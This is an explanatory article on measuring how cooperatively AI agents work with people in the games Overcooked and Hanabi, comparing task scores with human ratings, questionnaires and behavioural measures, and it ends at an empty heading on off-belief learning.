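# Measuring how cooperative an AI agent is with people: human judgements alongside task reward

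## What a shared score measures and what people are asked

Research on human-AI cooperation studies AI agents that work with people towards a common goal. An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions, and a policy is the rule by which an agent or a person chooses them. Researchers often test such agents in small cooperative games, where the obvious measure of success is the task reward, meaning the points that a person and an agent earn together. Cooperativity is how well the agent supports its partner, adapts to them and coordinates with them, and a pair can score well without much of it. Many researchers therefore also collect human judgements, which may be ratings, rankings, choices between agents or comments in people's own words. Papers in the field often call all of these "qualitative feedback", although strictly only comments and interviews are qualitative.

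### Two cooperative games

Overcooked is a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions into a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points, and the goal is to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. At each timestep a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. The kitchen's layout determines what kind of coordination the pair needs. In Cramped Room the cooks easily collide. In Forced Coordination neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit passing onions across a central counter is quicker than carrying them around it, though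 beginners may miss this.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, as a test for AI. Each player holds four or five cards and sees everyone's hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint points out every card of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. It uses one of eight shared tokens, which the team can recover by discarding. A wrong play loses the team one of its three lives. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores zero if it loses all three lives. Many earlier AI studies instead counted the cards played up to that point. There are too few hints to identify every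 card, so good players also reason about why a teammate acted. For example, if a teammate uses a hint to point out a single red card, that card is probably playable.

### A score that belongs to the pair

Both games are cooperative tasks with a shared reward. At each timestep t the game is in a state s, the agent and the person each act, and a reward function R converts the state and the two actions into points that both receive. The expected return of the pair is:

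J(agent, human) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, a_agent, a_human) ]

E stands for the average over chance events and any randomness in the two policies. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later points less weight; with γ = 1, J is the average final score. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) define the value of two policies this way in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. J depends on both policies, and the formula does not split the total between them. An agent has a value only once someone specifies its partner or, as Liang and colleagues do, a population of partners to average over.

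Two pairs can get the same score in Overcooked even if their agents do very different amounts of the work. Suppose each pair delivers five soups, for 100 points, which takes fifteen onions and five trips to the serving counter. In the first pair, the person puts in eight onions and serves two soups, and the agent does the rest. In the second, the person puts in fourteen onions and serves all five soups, while the agent puts one onion in a pot and then stands in a corner.

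Subtracting what the person would have scored alone from the shared score would estimate the agent's contribution, but not how cooperative it was. If the first person would have scored 60 alone and the second 100, then the first agent added 40 points and the second added none. However, an agent could add 40 points by working on its own side of the kitchen and ignoring what its partner was doing. The subtraction also requires solo games that nobody played, and the result would change with the person.

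The second pair is plausible because people compensate for poor agents. Liang and colleagues say they collected ratings because people adapt to an agent's deficiencies and do the task themselves, which narrows the gap in score between good and bad agents.

### Self-play, cross-play and human partners

An agent needs partners to train with, and human partners are slow and expensive. The cheapest substitute is self-play, in which the agent plays with a copy of itself. Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at competitive games such as Go, but Bard and colleagues explain why this does not imply similar success in cooperative games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does, but in a cooperative game the value of a strategy depends critically on what the teammates do.

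Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference between competition and cooperation with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects 8 points because it assumes the human will make the best reply. When the human makes a mistake, the pair gets 1, the worst possible outcome.

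Copies of an agent can also settle on private conventions. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable, a code that no human would immediately understand. Researchers can look for such codes by pairing agents from separate training runs, a test called cross-play. If the score drops well below the self-play score, each agent has probably been relying on habits that its new partner lacks. The learning methods that Bard and colleagues tested produced agents that scored reasonably well in self-play but were unreliable with unfamiliar teammates.

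Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner the agent did not train with. Cross-play is one test of it, but both players are machines, often trained with the same method. People differ in skill, speed and style, and they keep learning during the game, while the agent's policy usually stays fixed.

Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of agent by pairing them with people. The first kind had trained in self-play, the second in a population of agents where mutated copies of the best performers periodically replaced the worst, and the third with a simple model of human play. The researchers had recorded about 16 games between people on each layout. They fitted the human model to some of these games and kept the rest for testing. They then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five layouts with one kind of agent. Pairs with the agent trained on the human model scored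 significantly higher overall. They scored higher on three layouts and roughly the same as the best alternative on the other two.

The advantage was smaller than in simulation, where a fixed imitation of a human player took the person's place. Carroll and colleagues guess that real people worked out how to get results from awkward partners. They did not test this directly, but their observations of play fit the guess. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept to one route for delivering soup even when a cook was blocking it, and people learned to keep clear. In Coordination Ring, a layout with a circular path, agents and people collided until the person gave way. When a person learns to make way, the pair's score goes up, though the agent is no more cooperative than before.

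In one version of Asymmetric Advantages, a layout where each cook is better placed for different jobs, the human-model agent left most of the hard work to the simulated human. Average reward, which Carroll and colleagues used in simulation as a proxy for coordination ability, does not show this.

### What people are asked

The simplest question is a single Likert item, a statement or question with an ordered set of answers. Liang and colleagues had 80 people play Overcooked with nine different agents and, after each round, rate the agent's ability to coordinate with them on a five-point scale from "very poor" to "very good". The ratings mostly followed the scores, and they add information mainly where the two differ. On the harder of the two layouts, for example, one change to the training method did not raise the score over the older method, yet people rated the resulting agent more favourably.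 An item like this is short enough to repeat after every game. But "coordinate" may mean speed to one player and staying out of the way to another, and a single answer gives no way to check how much of it is noise.

A questionnaire scale combines several items into one number. Errors in the individual answers partly cancel, and the researcher can check whether answers to the different items are consistent. However, the form is longer, and people usually fill it in once, at the end, when the last few minutes may affect how they remember the whole session.

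Asking people to choose between agents avoids the problem that one person's rating of 5 may mean the same as another's 3. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), participants named the robot they most preferred working with after every nine trials, so that the researchers could follow preferences as they formed. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), participants chose at the end which robot was easier to work with and, separately, which they preferred. A choice shows which agent someone prefers but not by how much, and someone who dislikes both still has to pick one. A ranking can compare several agents, but participants have more to remember as the list grows. Choices and rankings are normally stated preferences, which have no consequences for the participant. A revealed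 preference is a choice with consequences, such as having to play the next round with the chosen agent.

Free-text comments can supply the reasons behind people's ratings, and sometimes they change how one should read the numbers. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, studied explainable AI (XAI), meaning systems that give people some account of what they are doing. They had 38 people play Overcooked with an agent that announced its next subtask aloud, displayed the same message as text, or did neither. One person in the text group wrote that they had noticed the messages only in the last session, and others reported much the same. These people were therefore partly rating an agent whose messages they hadn't noticed, which nobody could have known from the ratings alone. Another participant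 complained that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing something else. Such comments are hard to count, though, because people write about whatever struck them and researchers choose which remarks to print.

Workload forms measure how demanding a person found the task. The usual one is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which dates from the 1980s. *A methodological framework and experimental protocol for proactive human–robot collaboration* lists its six dimensions as mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, performance and frustration. In principle, the form should show when a person is making up for an idle partner, since their effort should rise while the score stays the same. But none of the six dimensions is about the partner. A fast game is tiring with any partner, and an idle agent may make the task less demanding than one that tries to help and gets in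 the way. Fernandes and Sardinha collected the form after each of four sessions and found no significant difference in workload between the people who heard the messages and those who read them.

### Hoffman's fluency questionnaire

Many of the questionnaire items people answer about game-playing agents come from research on robots. Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration*, collected the questions and behavioural measures then used to measure "fluency", which he defines as the coordinated meshing of joint activities in a well-synchronised team. The questionnaire has several subscales, each a small set of items on one theme. Tsitos and Dagioglou (2022), in *Enhancing Team Performance with Transfer Learning During Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Learning*, used most of these subscales, some with changes, in a task where a person and a learning agent each steered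 a robot arm along one axis. The table compares their reliability figures with those Fernandes and Sardinha reported.

| Subscale | Example of an item | Alpha, Tsitos and Dagioglou | Alpha, Fernandes and Sardinha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The human-robot team worked fluently together. | 0.90 | not given |
| Robot's relative contribution | I had to carry the weight to make the human-robot team better. (reversed) | 0.28 | not given |
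| Trust | The robot was trustworthy. | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Positive teammate traits | The robot was committed to the task. | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Improvement | The robot's performance improved over time. | 0.91 | not given |
| Working alliance | The robot perceives accurately my goals. | 0.73 (selected items) | 0.76 (bond items only) |

Reliability is how consistently a scale measures whatever it measures. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, where values near 1 mean that the items agree. If the k items of a scale have similar variance and an average correlation of r, then alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Adding items with the same average correlation raises alpha. With r = 0.26, two items give an alpha of 0.41 and eight give 0.74.

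Fernandes and Sardinha attribute their low figure for trust to the subscale having only two items. That explains at most part of it, because Tsitos and Dagioglou also used two trust items and got 0.83, which implies a correlation of about 0.7 between the items. The answers in the Overcooked study agreed less. All of these figures are rough, since one study had 38 people and the other analysis had 16.

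The contribution subscale comes closest to measuring who did the work, which the shared score does not show. Its alpha of 0.28 is very poor, probably because of its wording. One item is that the human was the most important team member, and another is that the robot was. Someone who thinks the partners mattered equally will disagree with both. The scoring reverses the first item, so those two answers count as opposite judgements of the robot.

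In Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues' *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), people rated a robot that displayed its decision tree higher on teammate traits and working alliance than one that gave no explanation. Here too, though, there was no significant difference on the subscale for the robot's contribution.

A scale is valid if it measures what its makers say it does, and a high alpha cannot establish that. The three improvement items in the table's robot-arm study are close to paraphrases of each other, so agreement among them is expected. One of the three also belongs to the fluency subscale, and "the robot was trustworthy" counts towards both trust and teammate traits. When two subscales share an item, a difference found on both partly counts the same answer twice.

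The HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, rates a short eight-item version of Hoffman's scale at 46%, or 6 of 13 checks. Hoffman defined fluency and reported tests of reliability and validity. The reviewers found no factor analysis, the standard way to check which items belong together, and they judged that the final items do not capture fluency as he defined it. Their judgement is understandable, since the item "the robot was unintelligent" has little to do with the timing of joint action.

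Fluency is also narrower than cooperativity, and other researchers have built questionnaires that measure perceived cooperation directly, such as the Perceived Cooperativity Scale. Researchers who borrow Hoffman's items usually alter them. For example, Fernandes and Sardinha changed "robot" to "agent", added an item and gave the questionnaire in two languages. Evidence for the original questionnaire applies only partly to altered versions like this one.

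Even so, the questionnaire can show differences that scores do not. In the Overcooked study, the silent group averaged 125 points and the two groups with explanations 114, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the bond subscale, which runs from 1 to 7, people who heard the agent speak rated it 3.2, compared with 4.3 in the text group and 4.7 in the silent group. This result remained significant after a strict correction for testing 13 subscales. Fernandes and Sardinha think that speech led people to expect commitments that the agent, which chose afresh at every timestep, did not keep. This is plausible, but only ten people heard the voice, and its quality varied between browsers, so they may have given lower ratings because of how it sounded.

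### Idle time and other behavioural measures

Hoffman supplemented the questions with four measures that a researcher can take from a recording. Human idle time and robot idle time are the shares of the task that each partner spends inactive, and concurrent activity is the share in which both are active. Functional delay is the time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's, and it is negative if the second partner starts before the first has finished. In the invented example above, robot idle time would immediately distinguish the two pairs.

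These measures only partly match what people perceive. Hoffman showed online participants simulations of a person and a robot at work. According to *MAD-TN* (2019), perceived fluency correlated most strongly with functional delay and also significantly with human idle time, but not significantly with robot idle time or concurrent activity.

Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, repeated the exercise with videos of a real robot and about 50 viewers for each measure. Most of the eight statements showed no difference between videos. Functional delay affected only two of them, and weakly. The clearest effect was that viewers found the team more fluent when both partners were active together and seldom idle at the same time. (Their account of Hoffman's result for human idle time is inconsistent: they cite it in one place as an effect and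 in another as the absence of one.)

Of the eight statements, only "the human was the most important member of the team" received ratings that varied with human idle time, and viewers agreed with it most when the human was busiest. Yet Hoffman had found it the weakest indicator on his scale and suggested dropping it. That is sensible for a measure of fluency, but it removes one of the few items relevant to whether the person did most of the work.

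All of these viewers were also watching teamwork they weren't part of. *MAD-TN* raises the possibility that an idle robot bothers a teammate more than it bothers an onlooker, and neither set of videos can show whether this is true.

Activity is a poor measure of help. Some participants in Liang and colleagues' study described agents that moved onions around for no evident purpose, and such an agent would have very little idle time. To distinguish help from activity, a researcher has to look at what one partner's action made possible for the other, which is the idea behind counts of constructive interdependence.

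## The 2021 Hanabi study, where scores were equal and ratings were not

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had people play Hanabi with each of two agents and compared the pairs' scores with people's opinions of their partners. SmartBot follows hand-written rules. Other-Play learned its policy through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more points. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it. Scores did not differ significantly, and people preferred SmartBot.

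### How the two agents play

SmartBot keeps a record of what all players can know about each card and uses it to work out what its partner may do next. Bard and colleagues explain that this lets SmartBot play a card it has identified without its partner realising, so the partner doesn't have to spend a hint on that card. In two-player games it also makes uncertain plays that may cost a life. Two copies of SmartBot average 22.99 points out of 25.

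The record is only reliable if the partner follows SmartBot's rules too. With a different partner, SmartBot can conclude that one of its own cards has no possible identity. When Bard and colleagues paired it with learned agents, it crashed because the agents made moves that its rules treat as impossible. After simple fixes, the pairs scored zero. SmartBot therefore looked like a poor match for unfamiliar partners. Siu and colleagues found no earlier study that had scored it with people.

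Other-Play addresses the private codes that agents develop in self-play, such as the "red" hint that signals a playable newest card. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, exploited the fact that Hanabi's colours are interchangeable. During training the agent plays with a copy of itself for which the colours are relabelled at random, and it maximises the average score over all relabellings:

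J_OP(π) = E_φ[ J(π, φ(π)) ]

Here π is the policy, φ is a random relabelling and J is the pair's expected return. A convention that depends on the colour red fails when the partner sees red as green, so training favours conventions that work however the colours are labelled. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note that the designer has to supply these symmetries, and that finding them in a new environment is computationally hard.

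Other-Play worked well with other machines. According to figures collected by Siu and colleagues, it averaged 24.1 in self-play and 22.5 in cross-play, while an earlier agent fell from 24.0 to 3.0. It averaged 15.8 with people, arguably the best published result, though the test was small, with one game per agent and only two deck orders. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, explained the team's expectations to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of them worked. He reasoned that if agents that have never played together do well, skilled people should do well with them too, and that people generally like what they do well with.

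Other-Play can still produce conventions that a person would need many games to work out. For example, some Other-Play agents use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card". If every colour carries that message, relabelling the colours doesn't change the convention, so the training doesn't discourage it.

### The experiment and the questions

Twenty-nine adults each played a practice game and then three games with each agent, for a total of 174 games excluding practice. The researchers balanced the order of the agents across participants. Sessions took place by video call and lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours. Everyone received $10 and the highest scorer received another $50, so participants had some reason to care about points.

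The study was single-blind, so participants did not know which agent they were playing with but the researchers did. This matters because people might rate a partner differently if they knew it was "state-of-the-art AI". Participants could still see how the agent played. A researcher on the call could also have influenced a participant without meaning to, which a double-blind design would prevent.

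After each game, participants rated twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Ten covered how well the participant, the agent and the team were playing, how the game went, teamwork, the agent's contribution, comfort, trust, reliability and the participant's own confidence. The other two concerned interpretability, that is, whether the participant understood the agent's intentions and whether the agent understood theirs. At the end, participants answered eight questions comparing the "first" and "second" agent. Most items came from Hoffman's collection, but Siu and colleagues analysed each one separately instead of combining them into scales.

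### What the ratings showed

In the final comparison, people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt better understood by it. They also judged that it played better, was a more reliable partner and understood the game better. Siu and colleagues tested each average answer against the neutral midpoint, and all seven differences were significant after a correction for the number of tests.

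The eighth question asked which agent caused more mental work, and the answers were split. Participants' comments help explain why. Some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Without the comments, the workload answers might have seemed to favour Other-Play.

The ratings after each game are more mixed. Siu and colleagues analysed them with mixed-effects regression, which gives each participant their own baseline so that repeated ratings from one person are not treated as coming from different people. On five of the twelve statements, the difference between the agents depended on participants' self-reported experience. On these, experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than SmartBot, while novices rated the two about the same.

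| Statement after each game | Size of t for agent × experience | p | Significant after Holm correction over 12 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel comfortable playing with this agent. | 3.56 | 0.0005 | yes |
| The agent does not understand my intentions. | 3.17 | 0.002 | yes |
| The agent and I have good teamwork. | 3.02 | 0.003 | yes |
| I understand the agent's intentions. | 2.27 | 0.024 | no |
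| The team is playing well. | 2.08 | 0.039 | no |

(The last column is a recalculation from the published results. The p-value for comfort follows from its t-value; Siu and colleagues print "< 0.0001", apparently a slip.)

Ratings of the statement "I do not trust the agent" did not differ significantly by agent or experience, although the same people said at the end that they trusted SmartBot more. A direct comparison can reveal a difference too small to show in separate ratings, but it also relies on people's memory of a long session.

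The ratings added information beyond the score. Agreement with "this game went well" correlated with the score at only r = 0.28, so the score accounted for about 8% of the variation in those answers. Ratings of the agent's own play had no significant correlation with the score.

### Whether the scores were equal

The regression gave t(158) = 0.374 and p = 0.709 for the effect of the agent on the score. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a sizeable one, and only a confidence interval would show how large. Siu and colleagues plot the scores but give no mean, coefficient or interval for this comparison.

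Another coefficient in the same regression gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in the agent's effect. The change from the first set of three games to the second has a coefficient of 5.28 points and t = 2.64, which implies a standard error of 2.0. The agent's standard error may be similar, because both the agent and the set divide each person's games in half. If so, the 95% interval for the agent would extend about four points either side of the estimate. This is only a guess, because the model also includes interactions, which change the meaning of each coefficient. But the study probably could not rule out a difference of three points, which would matter to most players on a 25-point scale.

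Individual results varied widely. One person's total over three games was 57 points higher with SmartBot than with Other-Play. The next four largest differences all favoured Other-Play.

The results of three participants are better evidence than the non-significant average that people can prefer an agent they score lower with. All three reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Their three-game totals were 57 with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot, 68 and 48, and 70 and 35. All three nevertheless gave the most extreme answer available in favour of SmartBot. Siu and colleagues singled them out for their high scores, so they are not typical.

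### How firm the rating differences are

Testing twelve statements for several effects each gives many chances of a false positive. Siu and colleagues corrected the final eight comparisons with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. They mention no correction for the ratings after each game. Five of the twelve interactions between agent and experience were significant, and three remain so when the same method is applied to all twelve. The claim that experienced players felt less comfortable with Other-Play is therefore better supported than the claim that they understood it less.

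The follow-up comparison of 10 "novices" and 19 "experts" has a different problem, which is that it seems to treat each person's three ratings of an agent as if they came from three people. Its t-tests have 85 degrees of freedom, which is 29 people times three games, minus two. In the worst case, where everyone gave the same rating three times, the t-values would shrink by a factor of √3. The smallest, for "the team is playing well", would fall from 3.55 to 2.05, right at the usual threshold for significance. The other four would still be at least 2.9, so experts did rate Other-Play lower on those.

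The analysis also treats ordered answers as numbers, as if the step from 1 to 2 were the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Siu and colleagues cite a 2010 article by Geoff Norman to support this. Treating answers this way often makes little difference when researchers compare averages. It is more likely to distort interactions, because someone who has already answered 1 cannot go lower, and this can shrink or create a difference between groups. An ordinal regression, which uses only the order of the answers, would be a useful check. It would probably not reverse the main result, since the two groups differed by more than one standard deviation on four statements.

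The sample limits the result more than the statistics do. Participants rated their own experience, and anyone who answered 5 or lower to "I am experienced in Hanabi" counted as a novice, including people who mildly agreed. Two-thirds of the sample were in the expert group, so the overall preference for SmartBot comes mostly from people who already had habits and expected a partner to share them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that all 29 participants preferred SmartBot, but Siu and colleagues claim only that the average answer favoured it.

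Siu and colleagues suggest that experts work by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. That is plausible. However, part of their support for it is that experience correlated significantly with the score for SmartBot (r = 0.247) but not for Other-Play (r = 0.188). With about 84 games for each agent, those two correlations are practically the same. (The printed p-value of 0.0023 for SmartBot should be about 0.02.)

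People also played only three games with each partner, which gave them little time to adapt. Human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards. Other-Play agents are instead trained to play with partners that were also trained to coordinate without preparation.

### What a Hanabi score measures

The meaning of "similar scores" also depends on whether a team that loses all its lives scores zero, as in the published rules (strict scoring), or keeps its points (partial scoring). Siu and colleagues define the score as the sum of the top cards on the stacks and say that the game ends after the third lost life, but they don't say whether the team then scores zero. The person whose totals differed by 57 scored at most 18 points in three games with Other-Play, a total that is easier to explain if some games counted as zero.

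In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) show how much the choice of rule can matter. They analysed recorded games between people, 2,040 games between people and three hand-written agents from a 2017 study, and simulated games among seven rule-based agents. The analysis included neither SmartBot nor Other-Play.

| | Two people | Person and AI | Two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, strict | 18.5 | 7.2 | 10.7 |
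| Mean score, partial | 20.3 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| Games lost on the third life | 20.5% | 57.4% | 26.0% |
| Mean cards played in those games | 8.9 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Mean score in all other games | 23.3 | 16.9 | 14.5 |

Under strict scoring, human-AI pairs scored 3.5 points less than AI pairs, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.5 less. Under partial scoring, they scored 0.4 points more, with an interval from 1.0 less to 1.7 more. Human-AI pairs lost all their lives more than twice as often as AI pairs. They had usually played several cards by then, and only partial scoring counts those cards.

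The near-tie under partial scoring also depends on which agents were in the simulation. Every AI-AI game lost by running out of lives involved an agent called Flawed, which will play a card even when it has only a 25% chance of fitting. Without Flawed, the AI pairs would average about 14.5 under either scoring rule, ahead of the human-AI pairs. Even then, the two groups would differ in agents and software, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of a human partner.

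Two agents that score equally under one rule can therefore score differently under the other if one loses all its lives more often. Strict scoring also makes differences harder to detect. In the human-AI games, the standard deviation was 8.5 points under strict scoring and 5.7 under partial scoring, so a study using strict scoring would need about 2.2 times as many games to estimate a mean equally precisely. If the 2021 study used strict scoring, that would be another reason its comparison was uncertain.

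### Measuring what hints imply

Fukushima and colleagues' own measure, the convention gap, concerns implicit communication. For each card someone plays, they calculate how likely the play was to fail given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. They average these probabilities and subtract the share of plays that did fail:

convention gap = average predicted failure − observed failure rate

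In one of their examples, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 is playable. Eight unseen cards match the hints, and three of them are playable, so the predicted chance of failure is 5/8. If people who play such cards fail less often than that, the gap is positive. The usual explanation is that the partner chose a hint, or its timing, to show that the card was playable.

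When people played with each other, the predicted failure rate was 31.4% and the observed rate was 5.3%, a gap of 26.2 percentage points. When people played with an AI, the gap was 16.4 points, but it varied widely by agent. It was 24.1 points with the agent Full and 20.2 with Intentional, which both choose hints according to what they want the person to do. It was only 6.2 points with Outer, which doesn't choose hints this way. Two people supplied 53% of the human plays, but Full and Intentional also did better than Outer in comparisons within participants.

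Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player uses only the game record, and the partner's choices carry nothing beyond their literal content. A gap in either direction is therefore evidence that the choices carried more than their literal content. It does not measure how much more, or whether the other player understood it. A larger gap also does not mean better play. Under strict scoring, people averaged 12.1 points with Intentional but 7.2 with Full, where the gap was larger.

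This is closer to what the 2021 participants complained about than the score is. The gap on people's plays would help show whether Other-Play's hints were useful to them, and the gap on Other-Play's plays would help show whether people's hints were useful to it. However, an agent that plays a card only when its information guarantees the card is safe has a gap of zero, whatever hints its partner gives. Neither gap would replace the ratings, since a person can benefit from an agent's hints and still dislike playing with it.

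### A result about two agents

The 2021 study compared one hand-written agent with one learned agent, so it cannot show that people prefer hand-written agents in general. Any difference between SmartBot and Other-Play could explain the ratings, including habits of the one trained model the researchers used. Later descriptions are often broader. Fukushima and colleagues summarise the study as finding that people preferred rule-based agents over reinforcement-learning agents, and *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) makes a similar general claim about rule-based agents. In TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning frustrates humans in teamplay, MIT study finds* (2021), Allen said of Other-Play that participants "hated it", but warned against extending the result to games and settings the team had not tested.

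Learned agents can also use hints that carry more than their literal content. Fukushima and colleagues also tested Off-Belief Learning, a method that trains a series of agents, each of which reads more into its partner's actions than the one before. When copies of the same agent played together, the convention gap rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth. Those games involved no people, but in a 2025 study of a wider range of Hanabi agents, people rated some learned ones highly.

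## The 2025 Hanabi study of what predicts people's ratings

The 2021 study could not show which of the many differences between SmartBot and Other-Play mattered to people. Siu, Peña and colleagues looked for properties of an agent that researchers can measure without human players and that predict how people will rate it as a teammate (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025). They had 241 people play Hanabi with agents from a pool of eight.

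A developer could use such a property during training, when asking people is impractical. Ross Allen, who worked on both studies, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that asking people for their preferences while an agent trains would take "millions of hours and personalities". He hoped instead for a measurable stand-in for human preference.

### Tests that need no people

The usual stand-in is a score with other agents. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes cross-play as a "cheap proxy" for a training method's potential with human players. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, object that this kind of cross-play pairs agents from separate runs of the same algorithm, and such agents may share habits that a stranger lacks. They define a stricter version, inter-algorithm cross-play, in which the partner comes from a different algorithm:

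J_inter(α) = E[ V(π_α, π_β) ], with β ≠ α

Here π_α is an agent trained by algorithm α, π_β is an agent trained by another algorithm in the pool, and V is the pair's expected score. Lucas and Allen warn that scores from different pools are not comparable, and that a pool full of similar algorithms favours agents of that type.

According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the researchers considered this test the best predictor of how an agent would perform with people. The 2025 study was able to examine the hypothesis that the test also predicted what people like.

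Ordinary cross-play may also be weak because the agents usually share code as well as an algorithm. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied the coding details of Other-Play in Yokai, a newer cooperative game. Across the 11 versions that played well enough, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. If cross-play fails to predict people's opinions, shared code is probably not the reason, although the test covered only one game and one algorithm.

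### Games, ratings and a button for questionable moves

Each participant played four games with each of two agents. Siu and colleagues analysed only the last three games with each agent, so that participants could use the first to get used to it. After playing with each agent, participants answered eight Likert items. Siu and colleagues added up six of these answers to form a teamwork rating. At the end, participants answered seven questions comparing their two agents.

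This design produces about 60 ratings per agent, but far fewer direct comparisons of any two agents. Eight agents form 28 possible pairs, so if the researchers spread people evenly across them, only eight or nine people compared each pair.

During the games, participants could also press a button to mark one of the agent's moves as questionable. A press records a judgement about a single move as it arises, whereas a rating after four games depends on memory. However, presses are hard to compare between people. Some players will press at every surprise and others only at an obvious blunder, and someone who has given up on the agent may stop pressing. A novice may also mark a clever move as questionable. The presses are most useful when read alongside the game record, which can show whether people object to moves that are demonstrably bad or to ones they don't understand. A more skilled agent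 would make fewer bad moves but might make more puzzling ones.

One of the eight agents chose its moves at random. It provides a floor for the ratings, but it can also distort the correlations because it is extreme on almost every measure. Including one very bad partner can make nearly any sign of competence appear to predict what people want, so the results without the random agent are more informative.

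### Entropy, coordination and dominated moves

Besides scores in self-play and cross-play, Siu and colleagues calculated several measures of how an agent behaves. Action entropy measures how varied its moves are. If p(a) is the share of its moves that are of kind a, then

H = − Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Two-player Hanabi has 20 kinds of move, since a player can play or discard any of five cards and can hint any of five colours or five ranks. An agent that used all 20 equally often would have an entropy of 4.3 bits, and one that used only four equally often would have 2 bits. An agent can have high entropy over a whole game and still be predictable at a given moment, because even one with strict rules may use every kind of move as the situation changes.

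Instantaneous coordination measures how much one player's move reveals about the partner's next move. It is the mutual information between the two:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

X is one player's move and Y is the partner's next move. The measure is zero if the two are unrelated. It goes back to *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which proposed rewarding agents for influencing each other's actions.

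Two players' moves can depend on each other for reasons largely unrelated to helpfulness. When one player spends the last hint token, the other cannot give a hint, and this alone raises the mutual information. A private code that no human would understand also raises it. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either player's moves, so an agent that makes only a few kinds of move will have low values on both measures. Evidence that one measure predicts people's ratings is therefore partly evidence that the other does.

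A move is dominated if another available move is at least as good in every case and better in some. The study's main example is discarding a card that the player knows is playable, when playing it would have scored a point. "Dominated" is slightly too strong here, because the discard recovers a hint token and a player could in principle use it to signal that the partner holds another copy of the card. Most people would still see the discard as a blunder.

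### What correlated with the ratings

The table gives four of the correlations with the teamwork rating, leaving out the random agent. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that the predictor accounts for.

| Predictor | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.332 | 11.0% |
| Action entropy | 0.301 | 9.1% |
| Score of the human-AI pair | 0.203 | 4.1% |
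| Inter-algorithm cross-play | 0.047 (not significant) | 0.2% |

People's scores with an agent explained only about 4% of the variation in how they rated it. The agent's score with unrelated agents explained almost none, so the hypothesis about inter-algorithm cross-play failed in this pool. Even the best predictor, instantaneous coordination, left 89% unexplained, so knowing it would only slightly improve a developer's guess at how a given person would rate an agent.

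People rated agents trained with off-belief learning among the best. This is evidence against the broad reading of the 2021 result, that people prefer hand-written agents to learned ones. The high ratings also make off-belief learning worth examining, because the method restricts the kinds of convention an agent can learn.

### How off-belief learning works

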